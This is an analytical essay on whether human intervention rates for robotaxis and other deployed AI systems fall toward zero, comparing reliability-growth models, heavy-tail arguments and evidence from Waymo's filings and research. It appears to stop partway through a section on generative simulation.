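# Do human intervention rates in deployed AI systems trend toward zero?

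## What counts as a human intervention and how its rate is measured

A human intervention is any act by which a person takes over from, advises, corrects or recovers an AI system in use. For example, a worker in an operations centre tells a stopped driverless taxi which way to go round a building site, or a clerk finishes a refund that a chatbot could not handle. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by a unit of work: miles, trips, orders, sessions or tasks. One would expect the rate to fall as a system improves. It is less clear how far it falls, and whether a lower rate means that people do less work or only that different people do it.

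The answer matters to anyone predicting when machines will work alone, because an onlooker cannot tell whether a machine is working unaided. A car with an empty driver's seat may still be getting help from someone elsewhere. Forecasters who overlook such help will expect full autonomy too soon and misjudge what the service costs and how many people it employs.

Few public figures could settle the question. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His office suspects that the companies are hiding how much their cars depend on remote staff. That may be true, but a company could have commercial reasons to keep even a favorable number private. More data is available in California than in most places. Robotaxi operators there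 must file quarterly figures on miles, trips and stoppages, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, but Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, claims confidentiality for parts of its filings.

### Kinds of intervention

The most visible kind of human intervention is a takeover by a safety driver, who rides in the vehicle to take control when needed, such as when a test car edges toward a cyclist. Companies testing in California had to report these takeovers, legally called disengagements, every year until the state replaced that count with other measures in April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

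Once the safety driver leaves the car, people can help it only through remote driving or remote assistance, which are easily confused. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's standard vocabulary, explains the difference with an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A driverless car comes up behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so it signals a person in the operations centre. If that person steers the car round with a joystick and a camera feed, this is remote driving, which means directly controlling a vehicle's movement from a distance. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance.

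Remote assistance can be very slight. In an example from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Most companies' remote staff only give this sort of guidance, but Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

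Some problems require on-site retrieval, in which a person goes to the vehicle. For example, Waymo has an arrangement with a towing company to haul away cars that have lost power, according to The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open*. Under California's new rules, an immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that requires a person to retrieve the driverless vehicle or drive it away.

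Smaller errands also count as interventions. A Waymo car cannot set off while a door is ajar. Euronews' *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (2026) describes a trial in Atlanta in which Waymo has drivers for the food-delivery firm DoorDash alerted to go and shut the door. One driver posted about being offered $6.25 for the job, plus $5 for sending proof.

Outside transport, human intervention usually means handing a case over to a person. For example, when a customer requests a refund for a damaged parcel and the chatbot has no rule that fits, an employee takes over the conversation and finishes it. In remote assistance, by contrast, the machine resumes its work after a hint.

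Human intervention is harder to notice when it happens after the fact, because the system never stops for it. For example, software might read expense receipts overnight, and a clerk might check them in the morning and correct the amounts it misread. If the clerk checks forty receipts and corrects two, counting checks gives a figure twenty times as high as counting corrections, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows which was counted.

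### Supervised cars, driverless cars and the operating domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels determine who must be ready to drive. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must take the wheel when the system requests it. At Level 4, nobody has to take over, because the system must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong. Level 5 is the same, but without limits on where and when the system can drive. A supervised car is one in which a person watches and stands ready to drive, whether the owner of a Level 2 car or the safety driver in a test vehicle. A driverless car runs at Level 4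 with nobody at the wheel.

SAE International assigns a car's level by the roles that the design gives to the person and the machine, not by how often the car needs help. A Level 4 car that requests advice every mile therefore has the same level as one that requests it every ten thousand miles. By Wendling's account, two cars that need a human decision to get past the double-parked vehicle can also have different levels. The car is Level 3 if a person steers it with a joystick and Level 4 if it follows instructions.

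A claim to Level 4 also applies only within what SAE International calls an operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, hours and weather in which a system is meant to work. These domains can be narrow. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle drives only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. In another, a truck carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along prescribed roads. Interventions can still occur inside the domain, since road crews can start digging there without notice. The company chooses the domain, which determines the difficulties the vehicle meets.

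### How a rate can change while the machine does not

An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the amount of work over which they were counted. Either number can change even if the AI system does not.

The intervention rate depends on which incidents people agree to count. The California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026) describes the state's reports as covering incidents in which a safety driver took control because of technical failure or "other concerns", which leaves much to judgement. The Robot Report, a trade publication, observed that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement in the 2023 reports. A safety driver may also take control believing that the software is failing, and a simulation of the incident may later suggest that it wasn't.

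Suppose a company logs 100 takeovers in a year, and simulation shows that 60 of them were unnecessary. The company can report either 100 or 40. If it switches from the wider count to the narrower one, its reported takeovers will fall by 60% even with the same software on the same roads.

Counts can also be too high. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adopted a category of "stoppage events", in which a vehicle has stopped when it should be moving. Waymo objected in a filing to the commission that, without expert review of each stop, it isn't always possible to be certain that the car needed the help it received. The point is sound, even though Waymo has an obvious interest in making it. A remote worker may answer a request just before the car would have resolved the problem on its own.

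Other help may not be counted at all. California's definition of immobilization seems to exclude a delivery driver shutting a robotaxi's door, because the driver neither retrieves the car nor drives it away. Developers can also reduce the number of requests by setting the software to ask for help less readily, and the count alone will not show whether the software can now handle difficult cases or is just guessing.

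The denominator is a subtler problem, because cars need help more often on some roads than on others. The overall rate is an average of the rates on each kind of road, weighted by each kind's share of the miles. Suppose a car needs help once per 1,000 miles on freeways and ten times per 1,000 miles downtown. If its miles are split evenly between the two, the overall rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per 1,000 miles. If the company moves nine tenths of the driving to freeways, the rate falls by about two thirds, to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, even though the car is no better on either kind of road.

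The overall rate can also rise while the car improves. Suppose the company's engineers halve the need for help on both kinds of road, to 0.5 and 5, while the service goes back to an even split between them. The overall rate then rises from 1.9 to 2.75, and a reader who saw only that rate would conclude that the car had got worse.

The choice of unit matters just as much, as Waymo's California figures for the third quarter of 2026 show. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles and about 4 per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, but miles had grown by 18% while rides had fallen by 3%, so the rate per ride must have risen by roughly a fifth (1.18 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.22).

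The average ride with a passenger aboard lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles, and the share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. As a result, the intervention rate worsened per ride even though it stayed flat per mile.

The flat rate per mile also doesn't prove that the driving software's performance stayed the same. Waymo was returning to freeways that quarter after a pause of more than two months, which may have made the average mile easier or harder. Waymo withholds the number of trips in each district from its public filing, so outsiders cannot adjust the rate for where the cars drove.

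### Three meanings of "toward zero"

People who say that human help is heading toward zero may mean the number of interventions per unit of work, the total number of interventions, or the human time per unit of work. Human time per unit is all the human work a service needs, whatever the workers' job titles, divided by the service's output. These three measures can move in different directions.

A hypothetical robotaxi company illustrates the difference. It starts with 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, and needs ten interventions per 1,000 miles. Some years later, its software needs only one per 1,000 miles, and its fleet is 20 times as large. We assume for now that each intervention takes a person three minutes.

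| | At the start | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Miles per day | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Interventions per 1,000 miles | 10 | 1 |
| Interventions per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours spent on interventions per day | 50 | 100 |
| Minutes spent per 1,000 miles | 30 | 3 |

The rate has fallen by 90%, which an engineer would call a success, but the total has doubled, so the operations centre needs twice as many people on shift. The growth in the example is steep but plausible. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that Waymo plans to grow from roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 about fourteen months later. If each car drives as far as before, the rate would have to fall by 80% over that time to keep the total constant.

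The last row of the table assumes that every intervention takes three minutes, which is the weakest part of the example. Easy cases may well disappear before hard ones. If each remaining intervention takes half an hour because somebody has to travel to the car, the company spends 1,000 hours a day on them. Human time per 1,000 miles is then 30 minutes, the same as at the start, even though the intervention rate has fallen tenfold.

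Human time per unit also includes time spent waiting. A test car that averages 25 miles per hour takes 400 hours to cover 10,000 miles. If its safety driver takes over once, for a few seconds, the intervention rate is tiny, but the car has used 400 hours of a person's working time, as much as an ordinary taxi would. Remote staff spend less time per mile because one person can attend to several cars, but they too must be on shift when nothing is wrong. The measure also includes time spent by people who tow cars and close doors, whom a count of remote requests leaves out. It is the closest measure to what most people mean by a machine that works alone, but the hardest to obtain because it requires a company's staffing records as well as its event logs.

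People hold roughly three views on where the intervention rate is heading. Some expect it to fall toward zero as developers find and fix failures. Others expect it to level off above zero because new and unusual situations keep arising. A third group thinks the human work moves to different jobs, or that companies and regulators deliberately keep people involved regardless of what the system could do alone.

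## The view that the rate keeps falling toward zero

The argument that the rate keeps falling starts from the fact that software corrections can be shared more easily than human experience. A robotaxi company that corrects how one car gets past a badly parked lorry can send the correction to every car it owns, whereas other taxi drivers learn nothing when one of them solves the same problem. Waymo (2023) described its software updates this way, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". A large fleet also runs into unusual situations sooner than a small one does, so a company should learn faster as it grows.

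### From failure to fix

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, gives the fullest recent account of this process. A program called the Critic searches recordings of the cars' driving for mistakes, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Riders and local residents also report problems. Automated tools then extract and label the relevant recordings. Waymo retrains its models on them, tests the new version in simulation and puts it through a safety review. The Critic covers millions of road miles a week, so engineers can focus on the hardest cases.

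Simulation matters because some dangerous events are too rare to practise on the road. Thirumalai's example is a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. In Waymo's simulator, the surrounding traffic reacts when the robotaxi brakes or swerves, so engineers can see how a different response would have turned out. If the simulation is realistic enough, the whole fleet can learn from an event that no car has encountered.

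Thirumalai still holds that nothing replaces miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because human supervisors may help the system through new situations without realising it. A safety driver who takes the wheel early at a confusing junction, for example, may prevent a failure that the engineers needed to see.

Waymo says this cycle lets its system "systematically address the long tail of driving scenarios", meaning the many situations that each occur rarely. Waymo is claiming steady improvement here, but it does not promise that its cars will stop needing people.

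### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress in reliability as a "march of nines." Each nine is a tenfold cut in failures, such as going from 90% to 99% success or from 99% to 99.9%. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

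He meant this as a warning. By his reckoning, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, even though it looks nearly finished. But if no nine costs more than the one before, a company that keeps paying for more nines will cut its failures by 90% with each one, and the rate will get as close to zero as its budget allows.

Karpathy's remarks give this view only limited support. He also told Patel that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done" and that the companies had moved the human out of sight rather than removed him, although he admitted he knew nothing specific about Waymo's operations. He gave his Tesla estimate from memory and did not say which failures he was counting.

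### The mathematics of reliability growth

Long before self-driving cars, engineers studied this kind of improvement as reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and fix its failures. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American military equipment, describes the usual procedure. Engineers test the system, trace each failure to its cause, change the design and test again to check that the change worked and broke nothing else. The early fixes tend to bring the largest gains because the most frequent failures show up first.

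In 1962 an engineer named J. T. Duane noticed a regularity in such programmes. He plotted the average time between failures against total operating time, with both axes on logarithmic scales, and the points fell along a straight line, according to ReliaSoft's *Duane Model*, a reference page from a maker of reliability software. Larry Crow later gave the pattern a statistical basis at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, which is why engineers call the result the Crow-AMSAA model. Its central formula is

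N(t) = αt^β

Here t is the system's total experience so far, such as miles driven, and N(t) is the number of failures to expect over all that experience. The number α is the count expected in the first unit of experience, and β describes how the count grows after that. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve:

rate = αβt^(β−1)

If β is below 1, the exponent β − 1 is negative and the rate falls as experience accumulates. If β equals 1, the rate stays at α, which means the system isn't improving. If β is above 1, the rate rises and the system is getting worse.

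Suppose a fleet has 100 failures in its first million miles and β is 0.5, so total failures grow with the square root of miles driven.

| Total miles driven (millions) | Total failures so far | Current failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 316 | 16 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 1.6 |

Each tenfold increase in experience divides the rate by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The rate approaches zero but never reaches it, and the total number of failures keeps growing. Between 100 million and 1 billion miles, the fleet has another 2,162 failures, more than twice as many as in its first 100 million miles.

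The formula also gives the mileage each nine requires, which Karpathy's rule leaves open. With β at 0.5, a full nine takes a hundred times as much experience as the fleet already has. A fleet at 1 million miles gets its next nine at 100 million and the one after that at 10 billion. These nines can take equal work only if engineers learn more from each mile as they go, or if the fleet grows fast enough to make up the difference. A fleet that doubles its total mileage every year needs about six and a half years for a hundredfold increase, and its nines would come more slowly as soon as its growth slowed. A lower β greatly reduces the experience needed, to about 27 times the existing total at 0.3.

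### Growth curves and California's takeovers

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) applied growth models to the takeovers that four companies reported to California from December 2017 to November 2019. In the best-fitting models, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 takeovers per 1,000 miles and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but its early takeovers all came from two cars that drove very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6 throughout.

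Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same records using monthly totals and allowed for the tendency of takeovers to cluster. They found that the rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, but found no trend at Zoox. Waymo's rate fell by 2% a month, which they could not distinguish from no change.

The two analyses of Waymo conflict less than they seem to. Waymo's true trend could have been anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise, given the margin of error that Pan and colleagues report. The earlier study's halving over two years is a fall of about 3% a month, well within that range. Waymo may well have been improving, but its takeovers were too irregular to be sure.

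In Pan and colleagues' model, the rate changes by the same percentage every month. This is equivalent to the march of nines if each month represents a fixed amount of work. At the fitted pace, Cruise would have needed about 32 months to add a nine and Pony AI about 16. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years comes to one every 20 to 30 months. His figure is roughly in line with what other developers were reporting, though the failures may not be comparable.

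Hong and colleagues compared several curves, which differ in whether failures eventually run out. In the Gompertz model, total failures approach a ceiling, so a fleet driving a steady mileage would eventually have almost none left to encounter. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the total keeps rising forever, but ever more slowly. Two years of records from Waymo, the company with the most miles, were not enough to tell which model is right. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the two scored 2,769.70 and 2,769.78 respectively.

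### The argument from generalisation

A growth model assumes that engineers learn about a failure when it happens. Rare failures therefore take a long time to find, since a fleet may drive millions of miles between one and the next. Supporters of large learned models think these models can avoid this delay. A person who has never seen a sofa in the road still knows to steer round it, and a learned model trained on enough varied data might do the same. One round of training could then remove many failures at once, including some that nobody had discovered, and the rate could fall faster than past trends would suggest.

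Patel made a version of this argument to Karpathy, suggesting that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which large models now provide from the start. For example, a model should understand somebody waving a car down the road without having trained on that gesture. Karpathy agreed that the new models are more general but replied, "I don't know how much we're getting for free," and said that they still have many gaps.

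Developers disagree about how far to rely on generalisation. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to make sense of scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. Waymo finds the model useful in situations far outside the car's normal training data but too slow to control the vehicle, so a faster system does the driving. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are relying on "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Thirumalai told Axios that such networks on their own fall short of Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. He has the experience to judge, but Axios points out that a standard built on years of road data also favours the company with the most data.

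*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers, provides some of the best evidence on whether scale helps. The researchers trained 84 models of different sizes to predict how the road users in a scene would move, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They then adapted models from this series to drive a simulated car through 30-second scenes. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

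Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures fell steadily as they used more computing power for training, roughly following a power law, the same type of curve as Duane's. This supports the generalisation argument because it suggests that a developer can reduce failures across many situations without working through them one at a time. The researchers caution that the range of computing power they tested was too narrow to establish a law.

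There was a complication. The results fitted better with a constant added to the formula:

failures = aC^b + K

C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and K is what remains no matter how large C becomes. If K is real, more computing power alone will never bring failures to zero. The researchers suspect that K comes mostly from limits of their study, including the dataset's size and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. K is also a poor measure of how often a car would need human help, because a car that drives more cautiously than a person did would fail the test without needing help.

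Other results suggest that models still benefit from seeing rare cases. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios to the training data worked better than adding random ones. A model that generalised perfectly from ordinary driving would get no extra benefit from rare scenarios. The finding therefore supports fleet learning, in which developers collect unusual events, more than it supports the hope that they can do without collecting them.

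A fleet may at least be able to learn from other road users as well as from its own driving. Baniodeh and colleagues also trained models only on the movements of other road users that Waymo's cars had recorded. Ten miles of this data were about as useful for training as two or three miles of a Waymo safety driver's own driving. Footage from elsewhere might be less useful, since all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, but any car in traffic has other road users around it whose movements could be used for training.

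### What the falling curve takes for granted

The growth formula assumes that the task stays the same. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold, then test in the heat. Its reliability may drop even though the design has improved. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* therefore restricts the model to tracking progress within one phase of testing. A robotaxi company starts something like a new phase each time it enters a new city or begins driving in snow, so a single curve through its whole history mixes several tasks.

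Whether the fixes work matters just as much. A change can introduce new failures, and with a learned model, correcting the car's behaviour in one situation may alter it in others. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every software or policy change as a repair and comparing failures before and after it.

Some failures will never be fixed. According to the National Research Council, military engineers put these in a separate category and often leave them unfixed because a repair would cost too much. These failures continue at a constant rate while the others disappear, so the overall rate settles at that level. A robotaxi door left ajar could be one of them, as long as paying a courier to shut it costs less than fitting doors that close themselves.

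Besides the problems of definition described earlier, a takeover count misses dangerous driving that the safety driver lets pass, as Pan and colleagues note. If drivers come to trust the car and intervene less readily, the rate will fall even if the car drives no more safely.

Even when all of this holds, a curve that fits the past may forecast poorly. The National Research Council panel accepted growth models for planning tests and tracking progress. But it declined to support using them for prediction without thorough validation, which it expected would usually show them failing "past the very near future". This is a serious problem for forecasts that extend a line from today's intervention rate to a date when people will no longer be needed.

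### What would refute it

One bad quarter would not refute this view. In one quarter, for example, Waymo's rate of remote help in California stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. If the company's total experience grew by 25% over those three months and β is 0.5, the rate should have fallen only to about 4.4, and a slightly harder mix of roads could easily hide a drop of that size.

A tenfold increase in miles would be a much stronger test, provided that the company kept to the same roads and the same definition of an intervention. With β at 0.5, the rate should fall by about two thirds. If it hardly moved, β would be close to 1, and the view would be wrong for that service. If the kinds of failure kept changing, with new problems arriving as quickly as engineers eliminated old ones, the fixes would not be bringing the rate any nearer to zero. This is to be expected if rare situations are numerous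 enough, which is the argument for a rate that levels off.

Deploying a fleet in a new city would separately test the generalisation argument. The fleet in the table has driven 100 million miles and now has 5 failures per million. If its software generalises well, the rate in a comparable new city should start close to 5. If the rate starts near 50, as it was after the fleet's first million miles, then most of what the software learned was specific to particular streets.

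## The view that the rate levels off above zero

The main argument for a rate that levels off comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. He made it in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), objecting to "drive/fail/fix" development, in which a company drives its cars until something fails, fixes the problem and resumes driving. That approach works when a few kinds of failure cause most of the trouble. Koopman worried about a heavy tail, in which rare kinds of situation are so numerous that together they make up a large share of what happens. Engineers could then fix problems for years and barely reduce the number of failures still to come.

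### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles. In a test of 1 billion miles, the car would meet each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers would fix them all. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The same test would reveal only about 1% of these kinds, and fixing those would lengthen the average gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

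Both cars start with the same failure rate, so an observer who knew only that rate could not tell which one was about to improve.

Koopman was writing about danger, which is not quite the same as needing help. A surprise leads to an intervention only if the car detects the problem and requests help, or if a person steps in without a request. A car that misreads the scene with full confidence may crash without requesting help, and a count of requests would not include that crash.

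Koopman still holds this view. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he predicted that companies would not remove people completely this decade, and probably not in the next. In his slides for a 2026 conference talk, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, he concludes that "remote assistants are here to stay". But in the 2025 essay he also describes the industry's history as a gradual reduction of human oversight "from 2% down to essentially zero percent". He seems to expect the need for help to become very small without disappearing, which is a milder forecast than his slogans suggest.

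In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman puts more weight than he did in 2018 on unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are combined.

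### How fast the surprises run out

A simple model shows how much the intervention rate depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the situations a fleet meets fall into kinds, ranked from most to least common, and the k-th kind has a frequency proportional to k^(−a). A larger exponent a means the kinds become rarer more quickly. With a = 2, the tenth kind is 100 times as rare as the first. With a = 1.1, it is only about 13 times as rare, so kinds far down the list make up a much larger share of situations. Suppose also that the software can handle any kind it has met once.

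After n encounters, the fleet has probably met most kinds with a frequency above 1 in n and few of those below it. Ignoring constants, the dividing line lies where k^(−a) = 1/n, which is at k = n^(1/a). The chance that the next situation is new is roughly the combined frequency of all the kinds beyond that line. Adding up k^(−a) from there onwards gives a total proportional to k^(1−a), and putting n^(1/a) in place of k gives

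chance of something new ∝ n^(1/a − 1)

The exponent a must be above 1, because otherwise the frequencies on an endless list would add up to infinity.

Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives this result for a very simple learner that memorises each case it sees, and confirms it on simulated data with the same two values of a. Novikov's *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives a short proof and notes that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had reached the same formula independently.

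The table starts each fleet at 100 surprises per million miles and shows what further experience achieves.

| Experience | Surprises per million miles, a = 2 | Surprises per million miles, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| 10 times as much | 32 | 81 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 66 |
| 1,000 times as much | 3.2 | 53 |

Ten times the experience cuts surprises by about 68% when a is 2, but by only about 19% when a is 1.1.

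The formula describes the same type of curve as the reliability-growth model, with β equal to 1/a, so a full nine again takes 100 times as much experience when a is 2, but 100 billion times as much when a is 1.1. People who expect steady improvement and people who expect a plateau can therefore accept the same formula and disagree only about the value of a. Novikov argues that this value depends mainly on how often different situations occur and much less on who or what is learning. If he is right, a company cannot fix a bad exponent just by learning faster from each failure.

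### Estimating what is still unseen

A company could estimate the exponent from its own logs. Statisticians call the combined probability of everything not yet observed the missing mass, and the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) explains.

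For example, a robotaxi company might sort 10,000 requests for help into 600 kinds and find that 300 of the kinds occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next request is of a new kind is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3%. This works because a request picked at random from the log has a 3% chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

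The same log gives an estimate of the exponent, a. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, when the tail follows a power law or something close to it, the share of kinds seen exactly once approaches 1/a. Here that share is 300 out of 600, so a is about 2. If about 545 of the 600 kinds had occurred only once, a would be about 1.1. With a at about 2, their formulas also predict that the company would find about 250 new kinds by doubling the log.

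The Good–Turing estimate works well for heavy-tailed distributions. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that hardly any method could converge faster for them. However, the estimate assumes independent observations from a distribution that does not change, and requests for help meet neither condition. A storm can produce hundreds of similar requests in an hour, and next year's roadworks may not resemble this year's.

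The answer also depends on how the company sorts its log. It could put every flooded street in one category or give flooded streets at night their own. Finer sorting tends to leave more categories with a single example. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a "case" may mean a whole driving situation or just a patch of an image. It also notes that a rare case need not be difficult, even for a system that never saw it during development. A company that sorted everything its cars encountered would therefore overestimate how often they needed help. Sorting only the requests for help avoids this problem but leaves out the mistakes the cars made without asking.

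### Slow decline and a true floor

A heavy tail alone does not make the rate level off above zero. If the list of situations does not change, each fix permanently removes a problem, so the rate keeps falling toward zero even when a is 1.1. If the list is also finite, Hutter shows that the decline eventually becomes exponential, which is faster than any power law.

Koopman's example of 100,000 kinds of surprise behaves this way. All the kinds are equally common, so the rate of surprises would fall by about 63% after 100 billion miles of driving and fixing, and by 95% after 300 billion. Waymo's fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. At that scale the rate would look flat for many years, and a forecaster concerned with the next decade could treat it as flat. But the "ceiling" in the example is a limit on what a company can afford to test, so a much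 larger fleet could still improve.

For the rate to level off permanently, something has to replace the problems that engineers remove. New kinds of situation could do this. If ν new kinds arrive per million miles and each needs m interventions before engineers fix it, then

floor = νm interventions per million miles

If two new kinds of problem appear every million miles, and each causes five interventions before engineers fix it, the rate cannot settle below ten interventions per million miles. If engineers learn to fix each kind after a single intervention, that minimum falls to two.

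A company can lower this floor by fixing problems faster, but not by driving more. If 20 new kinds of situation arise each year, a fleet that drives ten times as far meets a tenth as many new kinds per million miles, so ν falls. But it also meets each new kind ten times as often while engineers are working on a fix, so m rises to match and the floor stays the same. Suppose each kind stops a car once per million miles and a fix takes a tenth of a year. On average, two kinds are then awaiting a fix at any time, and they cause two interventions per million miles in any fleet large enough to reveal them promptly.

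Koopman writes that "the world is always changing", but he does not estimate how quickly new kinds of situation arise. Many of his examples are old. The list of local difficulties in his 2026 essay includes chairs left out to reserve parking spaces, students dashing across a busy road from a bus and the crush outside schools on the first day of term. A car that meets these for the first time is working through a set of situations that already exists, so these examples support a slow decline better than a floor. New types of vehicle and new traffic rules would add to that set. Entering a new city also brings situations that are new to the fleet, but only until the company stops expanding.

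Another of his essays, *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, warns that each tenfold growth in a fleet brings "a fresh batch of challenges", because a one-in-a-million situation will happen to somebody's car once there are a million cars. Fleet growth of this kind raises the total number of interventions but not the rate per mile.

Imperfect learning could also keep the rate above zero, even if the environment never changed. In one version of Novikov's model, a learner masters an unfamiliar kind of situation with probability w when it comes up and forgets a familiar one with probability u. The share of situations it can handle settles at w/(w + u). If w is 90% and u is 1%, the system keeps failing in about 1.1% of situations indefinitely. Retraining could have this effect on a self-driving car if the new software lost some of the old version's abilities. Novikov also proves that performance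 in his model can get worse only through forgetting or a change in the environment, so a rate that rose on the same roads, under the same counting rules, would be a sign of one or the other.

Some fixes may not work. Koopman points to a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end networks make unwanted behavior hard to remove. Such a problem would raise the level at which the intervention rate settles, as do the failures that engineers choose to leave unfixed.

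The last source of a floor is ambiguity. Hutter shows that if the correct answer to the same question varies at random, no amount of data will bring a learner's errors to zero. On the road, a pedestrian almost completely hidden behind a van is hard for any system to detect. This limits how few mistakes a car can make, but it does not necessarily limit how rarely the car asks for help. A remote worker looking through the same cameras cannot see the pedestrian either, so the company gains little by asking. People also misjudge scenes they can see clearly, as when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Ambiguity keeps people involved only where their judgement is better than the car's, or where the company wants a person to make the decision.

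### How far generalisation helps

The calculation of how fast surprises run out assumes that learning about one kind of situation teaches the software nothing about the others. Novikov lists this among his model's limitations. Hutter suggests that his results might roughly carry over if similar situations formed fixed groups, but he thinks it more plausible that the groups would change as the learner saw more data. Because the calculation assumes no generalisation, it cannot be evidence against it.

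A modest amount of generalisation would make a large difference where the tail is heaviest. When *a* is 1.1, a fleet needs 2,048 times its existing driving experience to halve its surprises. A better model that generalised well enough to halve them would have the same effect without the extra driving.

Combinations of ordinary features are the hardest test. A hundred features of a street can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and no company can collect examples of them all. Human drivers can't see them all either, but they still cope. Koopman describes a scene he had presumably never trained on, with a person at the roadside and a dog standing in the middle of the road. He slowed because something looked odd, then realised that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash he could not see.

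The example weakens his conclusion because human drivers face the same heavy tail without an operations centre to call, so the tail alone does not make outside help necessary. Koopman's forecast also depends on the claim that machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly at best. He accepts that foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) may handle more of the tail, but does not expect them to make cars acceptably safe on their own any time soon. That is a judgement about current technology, and better models could overturn it even if the roads stayed the same. But a car that generalises well most of the time must still recognise situations it cannot handle, and Koopman is right that learned systems tend to be overconfident in them.

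### Simulating what the fleet has not met

Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Waymo (2026) has since introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can type a description and get a scene with matching camera and lidar data, even of things Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo has used it to simulate a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

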